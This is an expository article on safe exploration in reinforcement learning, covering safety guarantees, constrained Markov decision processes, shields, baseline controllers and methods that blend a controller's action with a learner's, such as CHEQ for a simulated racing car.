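# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with baseline controllers and safety shields

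## What safe exploration requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns a task by trial and error. The learner acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Since it begins without knowing what its actions do, it has to try some whose results it cannot foresee, which is called exploration. A bad action in a video game only loses the game, but on a car, robot or helicopter it can wreck the machine or hurt somebody.

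Safe exploration is the problem of letting a learner gather the experience it needs while causing no harm, or as little as possible. One way to restrict the learner is to use a baseline controller, which exists before training and does the task acceptably though not optimally. Another is to use a shield, which checks each action against a safety rule and removes or replaces those that could break it. A violation is an event that the rule forbids, such as leaving the road.

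### A car learning to lap a track

Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, trained learners to drive a simulated racing car, and their task makes the standard vocabulary concrete. At each time step the learner receives the *state*: the car's velocity, its rate of turn, its steering angle, and 20 points along the centre line of the next 60 metres of track. It then chooses an *action*, which consists of continuous settings for throttle, brake and steering. The simulator moves the car, tyre slip included, and returns the next state and a *reward*:

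$$r = -r_{\text{fail}} - 0.2\, r_{\text{collision}} + 0.01\, (\mathbf{n}_{\text{track}} \cdot \mathbf{v}).$$

The last term rewards speed in the forward direction of the track. The collision term penalises hitting the boundary, and the failure term penalises the centre of mass leaving the track, which also ends the run, or *episode*. Leaving the track is the violation that Cramer and colleagues count.

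A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability distribution over actions. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{t+1}.$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Cramer and colleagues used 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%.

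A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards, a distribution of starting states, the discount factor and a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The car's state therefore has to include velocity and rate of turn, because position alone would not determine where the car goes next. Safe exploration is difficult mostly because the learner usually does not know the transition function.

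The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, so we can use it to compare braking with accelerating at the same point on the track. In practice, the learner only has an estimate of $Q^\pi$, fitted to its own experience.

The learner in most of the racing experiments builds on soft actor-critic (SAC). *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the algorithm's aim as succeeding at the task "while acting as randomly as possible". SAC maximises the expected sum of $r + \alpha \mathcal{H}$, where $r$ is the reward, the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much weight that spread gets. One neural network, the actor, holds the policy.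 Two others, the critics, each estimate the Q-function, and SAC uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate. SAC stores every step in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it for updates, so it can learn from the same experience many times. The same group's follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), made the tuning of $\alpha$ automatic.

### Why trial and error causes violations

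Cramer and colleagues began every training run with 1,000 steps of uniformly random actions. SAC drove very well by the end of its 1.5 million steps, but it frequently left the track throughout training. This is not a fault in SAC. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the general point that common exploration methods either choose actions at random or assume the best about untried ones, so they make no attempt to avoid danger. García and Fernández (2014) warned in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that such methods may make a hovering helicopter crash constantly.

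Faster learning is one partial remedy. In their follow-up paper, Haarnoja and colleagues trained the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk, without using any simulation. An untrained policy can make the robot fall, and too many falls eventually damage it. SAC needed about 400 episodes, or two hours, which the robot could survive, but a passenger car would not survive the equivalent training.

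The racing task already penalizes violations through the reward, but the critics can't learn from that penalty until the replay buffer contains a step that received it. Until then, the learner has no evidence that full throttle into a hairpin differs from full throttle on a straight, because it has only seen both rewarded for speed. One crash may not be enough either. The penalty arrives at the last step, many steps after the car entered the bend too fast. Each update revises the estimate for one step from the estimate for the next, so the penalty affects the estimates for earlier steps only gradually, and the car may crash again in the meantime. García and Fernández make the general point that under random exploration, a learner has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable.

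A learner may also cause harm despite a penalty if the reward makes up for it. If the collision term equals one at contact, a single step at 20 metres per second earns 0.2, which exactly offsets the penalty. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) add in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a hand-written reward can overlook a detail that the learner then exploits, and that even a correct reward does not guarantee that the trained policy behaves safely in states unlike those encountered in training.

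### Three strengths of safety

Safety guarantees can differ greatly in strength. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, define three levels of safety using a constraint function $c$ that is positive when the system violates the constraint. For the car, $c$ could be the distance from the centre line minus half the width of the track.

A **hard guarantee** requires $c \le 0$ at every time step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a minimum distance that a robot must keep at every moment, including while it learns, and notes that engineers often enforce such limits with a mechanism outside the learner.

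A **probabilistic guarantee** requires $\Pr(c \le 0) \ge p$, where $p$ can apply to each step or to a whole run. If each step is safe with probability 99.9% and the steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps is free of violations only 37% of the time. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the stricter requirement that the system stay inside the safe set for the entire run with probability at least $1-\delta$.

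A **soft constraint** only encourages safety. The designer may allow $c$ to exceed zero and penalize the learner for the excess, or may limit the expected total of violations.

Each level of safety requires a different amount of knowledge about the system. Soft constraints need no model of the car because the learner discovers danger by experience. Krasowski and colleagues point out that these methods can therefore be unsafe during training, especially at the start. Probabilistic guarantees need a probabilistic model, which engineers may estimate from data. Hard guarantees need a model that covers all of the real system's safety-relevant behavior, so a guarantee based on a model that omits wet tarmac does not hold in the rain.

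Hard guarantees also reduce performance, because a model that accounts for every possible disturbance rules out many actions that would have been safe. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends them where a single violation is catastrophic, as in a road collision, and considers soft constraints adequate in simulation or for recoverable lapses, such as going slightly too fast. A single robot can also combine these levels. Brunke and colleagues note that limits on the motors are typically hard, while limits on the robot's state may be soft.

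### A budget for harm

The usual way to write safety into the learning problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more cost functions $C$ and a limit $d$ for each. With a single cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d.$$

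For the car, $C$ could be 1 at the step where it leaves the track and 0 otherwise. The limit $d$ is the cost budget, and it stays the same however fast the car goes. Setting a limit improves on a penalty because the designer states how much harm is tolerable and does not have to guess how much speed is worth a given amount of harm.

The budget limits an average, so the same value can allow very different failure rates. Without discounting, and with at most one departure from the track per episode, $d = 0.05$ allows the car to fail in one episode out of twenty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that drives off the track at step 300 of *every* episode has an expected cost of $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, which is still within budget. When costs can recur within an episode, ten collisions in one run out of a hundred give the same average as one collision in each of ten runs. *Towards Probabilistically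 Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that a suitable choice of cost can make the budget imply a probabilistic guarantee, but the two are not equivalent.

Brunke and colleagues classify a limit on expected cost as a soft constraint. That label fits the formula, but a method can come with a stronger guarantee. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove under stated assumptions that, with high probability, their learner stays within that limit in every training episode.

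### Safety in training and safety in use

The definition of the constrained process sets requirements only for the final policy, not for the policies the learner tries along the way. Wendl and colleagues therefore require the policy $\pi_n$ to respect the budget in every episode $n$ from 1 to $N$. The learner may drive slow laps while it improves, but not unsafe ones.

Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam et al.) was an early attempt to meet that demand with neural networks. It keeps each update small to limit how far the new policy can exceed the budget, and the theory bounds the worst-case violation. That bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, so it permits large violations unless the updates are tiny. The practical case for the method therefore rests on its experiments.

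How much safety during training matters depends on where the training happens. A team that trains only in simulation can reset after a crash, so it may care only about the finished policy, but on hardware every crash matters. Safety during training also doesn't guarantee safety in use. A learner that has always had a shield to correct it may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions, so an engineer who removes the shield needs new evidence that the policy is safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) define safe reinforcement learning as requiring the system to satisfy its safety rule during both learning and execution.

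### Why the learner needs outside knowledge

A learner that starts with no prior knowledge can avoid all violations from the first step only by luck. If steering left is fatal in one possible world and steering right is fatal in another, and the two worlds have looked the same so far, the learner cannot tell which action is safe. Alshiekh and colleagues write that exploration without undesirable states "can only be achieved through the incorporation of external knowledge". *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, likewise calls some violations in training inevitable without full knowledge of the environment or perfect prior knowledge.

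*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) is about learners that get no resets and whose performance eventually becomes optimal in any environment a computer could simulate. Such a learner has to keep trying everything, because any untried option might be the best one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that if no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. Since the learner's own destruction is one such event, the learner ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

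Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every state is reachable from every other, so that no mistake is permanent. A simulator that can be reset nearly satisfies this assumption, but a real car does not. SAC is not meant to be optimal in every computable world, so the theorem gives no estimate of how often a racing car will crash. It does show that caution has to come from something other than the search for the best policy. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a learner that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit, the learner performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

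Baseline controllers and shields supply the missing knowledge in different forms. A baseline controller provides knowledge of what to do. In the racing task, the controller steers towards the centre line and aims for at most 8 metres per second. It drove the training track slowly but without failing. Researchers can blend its actions with the learner's, or let it take over in dangerous situations.

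A shield encodes what the learner should avoid. Alshiekh and colleagues compute theirs before training, from a safety rule in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about events over time) and a coarse model of the environment. A *preemptive* shield offers the learner only safe actions, while a *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose and then corrects unsafe choices. Both kinds must intervene before a violation becomes unavoidable. If a car is heading for a cliff, for example, braking must begin while the car still has room to stop. The model can be crude in most respects, as long as it does not underestimate the car's stopping distance.

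## Choosing and building the baseline controller

How an engineer can restrict a learner depends on what is available before training. The engineer may have only a working controller, a working controller and a rough model of the system's dynamics, or a model and a written safety rule but no controller.

### What each kind of prior knowledge allows

An engineer who has only a baseline controller can mix its actions with the learner's or switch between the two. Neither method needs a model, because the decision can be based on how closely the learner's critics agree about future reward. Cramer and colleagues take this approach and require only that the controller stay the same over time and have no internal state. The second condition rules out, for example, a controller that adds up past errors. The running total would affect the controller's next action without appearing in the state that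 the learner observes, so the problem would no longer be Markov.

A guarantee proved for the baseline controller can carry over when that controller is combined with a trained policy. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) starts from a controller that provably reaches a goal region and stays there. At each step, the method uses a critic's estimate to choose between that controller and an already trained policy. Under stated assumptions, the combination still reaches the goal. The proof holds whether the controller came from control theory, a rule of thumb or engineering practice. But it covers only reaching the goal, so a car proven to arrive could still leave the road on the way.

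The engineer also needs a model to check, before each action, whether the controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) assumes that the dynamics are known exactly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead learns the dynamics during training, using a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to every prediction, so its safety guarantee holds only with high probability. This method still needs a linear controller and a region that the system never leaves under that controller, and computing the region requires some model of the system near its resting point.

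A shield can be built from a model and a written safety rule, without a baseline controller, as Alshiekh and colleagues do. If the model is estimated from data, the shield has to allow for errors in it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shields built on estimated probabilities with no allowance for error often failed to meet their safety threshold when there were few samples.

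### A path-following controller for the racing car

For driving, the obvious baseline is a controller that follows a line. One such controller, *pure pursuit*, picks a point on the line some distance ahead and steers along the arc that leads to it. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues use pure pursuit as the safe controller on an F1TENTH car, a one-tenth-scale racing car.

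Cramer and colleagues use a *Stanley controller* instead. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, describe the robot of that name, which won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. In the racing task, the steering angle is

$$\delta = \psi + \frac{0.5\, e}{v + 1},$$

where $\psi$ is the heading error (the angle between the car and the track), $e$ is the distance of the front axle from the centre line in metres, and $v$ is the speed in metres per second. The first term turns the car parallel to the track and the second brings it back to the middle. With a heading error of 0.1 rad, an offset of 0.5 m and a speed of 4 m/s, the second term is $0.25/5 = 0.05$, so the controller steers by 0.15 rad, or about 9 degrees. At 24 m/s the same offset adds only 0.01 rad, which is sensible because a small steering angle moves a fast car sideways quickly. The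 1 in the denominator prevents a division by zero when the car stands still.

Another rule sets the target speed from the radius $R$ of the curve directly in front of the car:

$$v_{\text{target}} = \min(0.4\,R,\; 8)\ \text{m/s}.$$

A curve with a radius of 10 m gives a target speed of 4 m/s, and any curve with a radius above 20 m gives the maximum of 8 m/s. A car that holds these speeds never needs more than $8^2/20 = 3.2$ m/s² of sideways acceleration, about a third of gravity, which leaves a wide margin of tyre grip. The controller applies throttle below the target speed and brakes above it, in proportion to the difference. This is a *proportional controller*, and the constant of proportionality is its *gain*.

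The whole design has a few constants that an engineer can tune by hand, and it leaves the learner a great deal to improve, more than a better baseline would. In *Residual Policy Learning for Vehicle Control of Autonomous Racing Cars*, Trumpp, Hoornaert and Caccamo (2023) added a learned correction to a classical controller that already followed a racing line, which cut lap times by 4.55% on average over twelve simulated tracks. *RLPP* (2025) adds a learned correction to pure pursuit on a real F1TENTH car, where the gain was at most 6.37%.

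### Controllers that come from training

Many systems have no textbook controller of this kind. For these, the engineer can train a baseline policy in a simulator, where failures do no damage. Wendl and colleagues did so for a real remote-controlled race car, using a simulator built from the physics of the vehicle. Any simulator is somewhat wrong, so the policy should stay within the cost budget in every system that differs from the simulator by up to an assumed margin. The proof for their algorithm, SOOPER, assumes a safe policy of this kind, so an engineer who underestimates the margin loses the guarantee.

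Recorded data can replace the simulator. In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained a baseline policy on 2 million recorded steps of a simulated navigation task. Their method fits a model to the data and penalises the policy for going where the model is uncertain. The resulting policy respected the cost limit and still did the task tolerably. However, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer* that collecting the data involves failures too, and that the data's coverage limits how good the policy can become.

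Daneshmand and colleagues needed a controller for a narrower job, catching a legged robot about to fall and bringing it back to standing. They trained one for each of three simulated robots by switching off the reward for moving forward and starting each episode in an awkward position. The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, started with random joint angles, a random body height that could be close to a fall, and up to 18 degrees of roll and pitch.

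Training such a controller can itself cause falls. Learners backed by finished controllers fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often than learners without one, but training the controllers had caused 17,723 falls on the four-legged Ant alone. When Daneshmand and colleagues counted all the falls from controller training as part of a single training run, the reductions shrank to factors of 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. These smaller figures matter if the controller has to learn on hardware. If it learns in simulation, or if many later runs reuse it, the larger figures are closer to the actual benefit.

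### Safe alone, unsafe after a handover

When the racing controller drives alone, it does not need to exceed 8 m/s, but a learner may be travelling at 28 m/s in the middle of a bend when the controller takes over. Cramer and colleagues therefore reduce the braking gain at high speed. The gain is 0.25 up to 8 m/s, then falls linearly to 0.05 at 28 m/s. At 28 m/s with a target of 8 m/s, the braking command is $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, instead of the 5 that a gain of 0.25 would give.

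The braking gain is lower at higher speed because braking and cornering share a tyre's limited grip. Braking hard in a fast bend uses up the grip that holds the car on its curve, and the car slides off. The lower gain avoids this, but the car stays too fast for longer.

No choice of gain makes every handover safe. The target speed depends on the curve directly ahead, so the controller starts braking only when it reaches the bend. At 8 m/s, a curve of radius 10 m requires $8^2/10 = 6.4$ m/s² of sideways acceleration, which good tyres can supply on dry tarmac. At 16 m/s it requires 25.6 m/s², more than two and a half times gravity, which ordinary tyres cannot supply. Whether a handover at a given point on the track is safe therefore depends on the car's speed. On new tracks, the controller finished every run when it drove alone, but some handovers to it failed.

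A good record for the controller running alone is therefore evidence only about the states it reaches by itself. An engineer needs to know the other states from which it can still avoid a violation, called the *recoverable states*. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that backup policies in general work only from a subset of states.

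Bastani gives an exact definition. Let $f$ be the dynamics, $\pi_b$ the baseline controller, and $X_{\text{safe}}$ the set of states that break no rule. Let $X_{\text{inv}}$ be an *invariant set*, a region in which the controller can keep the system safely for ever. For the racing car, it might contain the states in which the car is slow, near the centre line and pointing along the track. Now let the controller drive from a state $x$, so that $x_0 = x$ and $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, \pi_b(x_i))$. The state $x$ is recoverable if

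$$\text{for some } t < N:\quad x_t \in X_{\text{inv}} \ \text{ and } \ x_i \in X_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } i \le t.$$

In words, the controller returns to the invariant set within $N$ steps without breaking any rules on the way. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) gives the simplest example, a robot that can still brake safely to a stop. Goodall requires the recovery to succeed with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ when noise or disturbances affect the outcome.

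The definition also implies that a controller is better if it can recover from more states, because the learner then has more freedom. Bastani notes that if a controller can only hold a robot still, its only recoverable states are the resting ones, and a learner confined to them would never move. He therefore builds the controller from two parts. One part holds the system at a safe resting point. If that point is unstable, like an upright pole on a cart, this part is a linear feedback rule, and a separate calculation finds the region in which the rule provably works. The other part brings the system to the resting point. For a car, it may just brake hard. Where no such rule is obvious, Bastani trains this part by reinforcement learning. To choose the starting states for that training, he runs the learner's policy for a random number of steps and starts the recovery from the state it reaches,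 if that state is still safe.

A state is recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from there, which is a stronger condition than the existence of *some* safe action. Evans and colleagues compute the states that meet the weaker condition before training, using a map of the track and a simple model of the car at constant speed. They divide positions and headings into a fine grid and remove every state from which all nine possible steering angles lead off the track. Then they remove every state from which all nine lead to a state already removed, and repeat until nothing changes. From each remaining state, at least one steering angle keeps the car among the remaining states. But when the learner picks an unsafe action, the car takes the angle that pure pursuit chooses, and the calculation does not guarantee that this angle is safe. Pure pursuit steers towards the middle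 of the track, so its angle will usually be safe, and the car never crashed in training. Finding the recoverable states would require repeating the calculation with pure pursuit's angle as the only option.

### Testing the controller before training

With an accurate model, a designer can find recoverable states by simulating the controller from many different starting states and checking which ones it gets out of. Choosing the starting states is difficult because those a designer makes up may differ from those a learner reaches. For example, Daneshmand and colleagues started their robots face up and almost at rest, but a robot that trips while running is moving fast, and a learner can end up face down.

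To fix this, they collected the states from a simulated two-legged walker in motion. They let it move without help and saved 200 states in which it had just crossed the line where the controller would take over. Without intervention, the walker fell from these states within about 20 steps in 88 to 97% of cases. They then started each candidate controller from the same states and measured its *catch rate*, the share of cases in which it brought the walker back to the safe region. Finally, they did ten training runs with each candidate.

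| Controller's catch rate | Falls during training (mean) | Final reward (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The best controller cut falls to about a quarter but somewhat reduced reward. With the other two, falls roughly tripled and the learner learned almost nothing. One of these could prevent 72% of otherwise certain falls, but it took over at every excursion, and the walker fell about once every 67 steps, compared with once every 210 with no controller. The reward a controller earned in its own training did not predict these results. The experiment covers only one robot and three controllers, so it does not show what share of otherwise certain falls, between 72% and 97%, a controller must prevent to be worth using.

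The share of successful recoveries also depends on the learner. On Ant, Daneshmand and colleagues saved the states in which two trained learners had triggered a handover and ran the same controller from each state. The controller kept the robot up in 91% of cases for one learner and 70% for the other. The first learner had learned to imitate the controller's actions only from successful recoveries, and it seems to have kept to states the controller could handle. An engineer who tests a controller before training may therefore need to test it again as the learner changes.

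A high catch rate does not help if the controller takes over too late or not at all. In earlier runs with the walker, Daneshmand and colleagues measured danger with a badly scaled combination of height and tilt. With that measure, the walker fell 33,000 to 35,500 times per run even with the 97% controller, hardly less often than with no controller. Across the runs that used it, 61% of the falls came in episodes where the controller had never taken over.

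## Blending the controller's action with the learner's

The controller in Daneshmand and colleagues' walker took over completely when the walker crossed a boundary, so a lot depended on where they had set that boundary. Blending avoids this all-or-nothing switch by using both the controller and the learner at every step. Each outputs an action, and a formula combines the two into the action that the machine executes.

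### Adding a learned correction

The simplest formula is a sum:

$$a = a_{\text{controller}} + a_{\text{learner}}.$$

In *residual reinforcement learning*, the learner supplies only the residual, the part of a good action that the controller leaves out. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) and *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) proposed the approach at the same time. Trumpp and colleagues and *RLPP* use it to learn corrections to racing controllers.

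Johannink and colleagues used it on a robot arm that had to push a block into the gap between two standing blocks without shifting or toppling them. Moving the gripper to the gap is a geometric problem that an ordinary feedback controller handles well. Once the blocks touch, their motion depends on friction, which is hard to model, so the researchers left that part to the learner. When the standing blocks were straight, the controller succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials, both alone and with the learner. When the blocks were out of line, the controller alone succeeded in 2 out of 20 trials, and the controller and learner together succeeded in 15. Training on the real robot took less than three hours.

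An untrained network can add large, arbitrary corrections to the controller's actions. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) limits this risk in simulation by holding the correction at zero for the first million steps and training only the value function, which gives a good estimate of how well the controller does by itself. The correction then starts near zero, with little randomness, so early actions stay close to the controller's.

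Recent work still uses the residual form. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a learned input to a controller designed from an approximate powertrain model, and the learned input only has to compensate for that model's errors. In robot manipulation, the base is now often a policy trained on human demonstrations. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a person steps in where such a policy fails and shows the learner which correction to make.

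The weakness of the sum is that the controller always acts at full strength. Cramer and colleagues note that it may counteract the learner as if the learner were a disturbance. In the racing task, if the learner takes the car 2 m off the centre line at 4 m/s to get a better line through a bend, the Stanley controller steers back towards the centre by $0.5 \times 2 / 5 = 0.2$ rad. The learner then has to add 0.2 rad in the other direction to hold its course.

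The further the controller is from the best behaviour, the larger the corrections have to be. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) compared a residual learner with the paper's own weighted method on a robot arm. The arm had to reach a target while keeping its joints in positions from which it could easily keep moving, but the controller ignored the second requirement. The residual learner improved on the controller's performance by 110%, and the weighted method by 282%. On a navigation task with a better controller, the improvements were much closer, at 95% and 116%. Rana and colleagues suspect that a residual can't easily express large changes, but did not test this explanation separately.

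### Weighting the two actions

The weighted form reduces the controller's influence as the learner's grows:

$$a = (1-\lambda)\, a_{\text{controller}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{learner}}.$$

The blending weight $\lambda$ is the learner's share of the blended action. At $\lambda = 0$ the controller acts alone, and at $\lambda = 1$ the learner faces the ordinary reinforcement learning problem without the controller.

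A small $\lambda$ protects the machine by keeping the executed action close to the controller's. Suppose steering commands run from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the controller steers full left. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the executed command stays between −1 and −0.6 whatever the learner does, so the car turns left even if the learner acts randomly. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the learner can straighten the wheels but can't turn right. This restriction is useful early in training, but a fixed weight keeps it in place even after the learner drives better than the controller. Cramer and colleagues trained racing learners with fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.7, and found that 0.7 gave better final driving but more crashes.

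Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, derived a related trade-off for their method, CORE. In the notation used here, blending multiplies the variance that noisy updates cause in the policy by $\lambda^2$. In exchange, the final policy may keep up to $1-\lambda$ of the controller's distance from the best policy. A weight of 0.5 therefore cuts the variance to a quarter but can preserve half of the controller's shortfall. (The distance is between distributions over actions, so half the shortfall does not mean half the lost reward.)

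Intermediate weights did best in the experiments. The best share for the learner was about 0.2 for balancing a pole on a cart and about 0.17 for controlling one car in a line of five, based on recordings from a public road. An engineer can find such a value only by training several times with different weights, which on hardware means crashes in every run.

### Setting the weight from the learner's confidence

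A simple remedy is to raise $\lambda$ on a schedule. Rana and colleagues did this in earlier work and found that the schedule is tedious to tune and that, once it ends, the controller no longer protects the learner in states it has never visited. A better weight would depend on how much the learner has learned about the current state.

CORE measures this by the *temporal-difference error*, which compares the critic's estimate before a step with the estimate after it:

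$$\delta = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t).$$

If the critic predicted the return well, the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state should roughly equal the earlier estimate, and $\delta$ is close to zero. A large error means that the critic understands this part of the task poorly. CORE turns the error into a weight by

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + A\,(1 - e^{-C|\delta|})}.$$

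The constant $A$ sets the learner's minimum share, $1/(1+A)$, and $C$ sets how quickly the share falls. For the racing task, Cramer and colleagues used $A = 7$ and $C = 0.02$. The learner then has full control at an error of 0, 88% at an error of 1, and 44% at an error of 10, and its share never falls below 12.5%. Since a step at 20 m/s earns only 0.2, errors of 10 should be rare. In their runs, $\lambda$ did stay high with this setting, and the car crashed often.

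The temporal-difference error has other problems as a measure of confidence. Calculating it requires the next state, which isn't available when the learner acts, so CORE uses the previous step's error, on the assumption that the two are similar. Rana and colleagues also call the error noisy in practice. When the outcome of an action is partly random, even a perfect critic has nonzero errors on single steps, so $\delta$ reflects chance as well as the critic's inaccuracy.

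Bayesian Controller Fusion treats the two proposals as two uncertain measurements of the right action. Each is a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l$ for the learner, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ for the controller. Multiplying the two densities gives another normal distribution, from which the method draws the executed action. Its peak lies where

$$\frac{a - \mu_l}{\sigma_l^2} + \frac{a - \mu_c}{\sigma_c^2} = 0,$$

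and solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \lambda \mu_l + (1-\lambda)\mu_c, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_l^2}.$$

The more certain proposal gets more weight. If the controller's standard deviation is 6 and the learner's is 1, the learner's proposal gets $36/37$ of the weight, or about 97%. Its share falls to one half only when the learner's standard deviation reaches 6.

To find the learner's deviation, Rana and colleagues train ten policies from different random starting points. They add the average of the policies' variances to the variance of the policies' means, so the total variance grows when the policies disagree. This total also includes the randomness that soft actor-critic adds for exploration, which doesn't reflect a lack of knowledge.

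The controller's deviation is harder to justify, because a controller of this kind always gives the same action in the same state. Rana and colleagues pass simulated sensor noise through the controller and measure how much its output varies. They also set a minimum deviation by hand, which was almost always larger than the measured one. Results depended heavily on this minimum, and in the navigation task, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Below that range, the controller dominated, and the learner failed to learn because it gained almost no experience of its own actions. Above it, the controller had too little influence to lead the robot to the goal, the only place with a reward. Cramer and colleagues used a deviation of 6 for the racing car. Training was stable and the final driving was good, but the learner's share stayed near 1 and crashes were frequent.

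With a suitable value, the method can be quite safe. In one navigation experiment with a fixed start and goal, the robot finished training without a collision, while the other methods that used the same controller all had several. In another, Rana and colleagues moved the robot to an unfamiliar arena partway through training. The policies' outputs began to differ, the controller's share rose, and the learner regained control as it gathered experience there.

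These results depend on a controller that avoids obstacles. When Rana and colleagues replaced it with one that drives straight toward the goal, the learner still learned faster than it did without help, but the controller was prone to hitting obstacles.

### How CHEQ works

Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning (CHEQ), by Cramer and colleagues, measures confidence by disagreement among critics instead of among policies. It extends soft actor-critic from two critics to five. Each training step proceeds as follows.

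1. The learner receives the state and the current weight $\lambda_t$ and chooses an action. The controller chooses its own action from the state alone.
2. The car executes the weighted mixture.
3. Each critic estimates the return of the learner's action, given the state and $\lambda_t$. The standard deviation $u$ of the five estimates measures their disagreement.
4. CHEQ calculates the next weight, $\lambda_{t+1}$, from $u$.
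5. The replay buffer stores the state, the learner's own action, $\lambda_t$, the reward and the next state. For each critic, a random draw decides whether the critic may train on this step. The probability is 0.8.
6. The critics and the actor train on a random batch from the buffer. Like soft actor-critic, CHEQ uses the lower of two critics' estimates of the next state's value, but it picks the two at random.

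The disagreement in the third step is

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{e=1}^{5} (Q_e - \mu)^2},$$

where $Q_e$ is the estimate of critic $e$ and $\mu$ is the average of the five. The map from disagreement to weight has two thresholds, $u_{\min} = 0.03$ and $u_{\max} = 0.15$. Below the lower threshold the learner has full control, with $\lambda = 1$. Above the upper one its share is 0.2. In between, the weight falls in a straight line:

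$$\lambda_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.8 \times \frac{0.15 - u}{0.15 - 0.03}.$$

Suppose the critics estimate 19.865, 19.955, 20.000, 20.045 and 20.135. Their standard deviation is 0.09, halfway between the thresholds, so the next weight is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$.

The new weight applies one step late because the calculation would otherwise be circular. The disagreement depends on the learner's action, and the learner uses the weight to choose that action. The weight starts every episode at 0.2, before there is any disagreement to measure.

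The random draws in the fifth step (*Bernoulli masks*) keep the critics from becoming copies of one another. If all five trained on the same data, their estimates might converge even for actions the data didn't cover. Each critic trains on a given step with probability 0.8, so all five train on it only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time.

Every run opens with 1,000 random steps, during which the learner's share varies between 0.2 and 0.3 and no network trains. The networks train for the next 4,000 steps, but the share stays small. After this warm-up, the disagreement among the five critics begins to control the share. A plausible reason for the delay is that untrained networks tend to produce values close to zero, so the critics may agree with one another before training.

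The thresholds are in units of return, so they depend on the reward function. A car at a steady 20 m/s earns 0.2 per step, a discounted total of 20, so a disagreement of less than 1% of that total reduces the learner's share to its minimum. Cramer and colleagues chose the thresholds from the range of disagreement they observed in a single training run. A lower $u_{\max}$ led to somewhat fewer crashes and a slightly lower final return. Another task would need its own trial run, which is a drawback on hardware.

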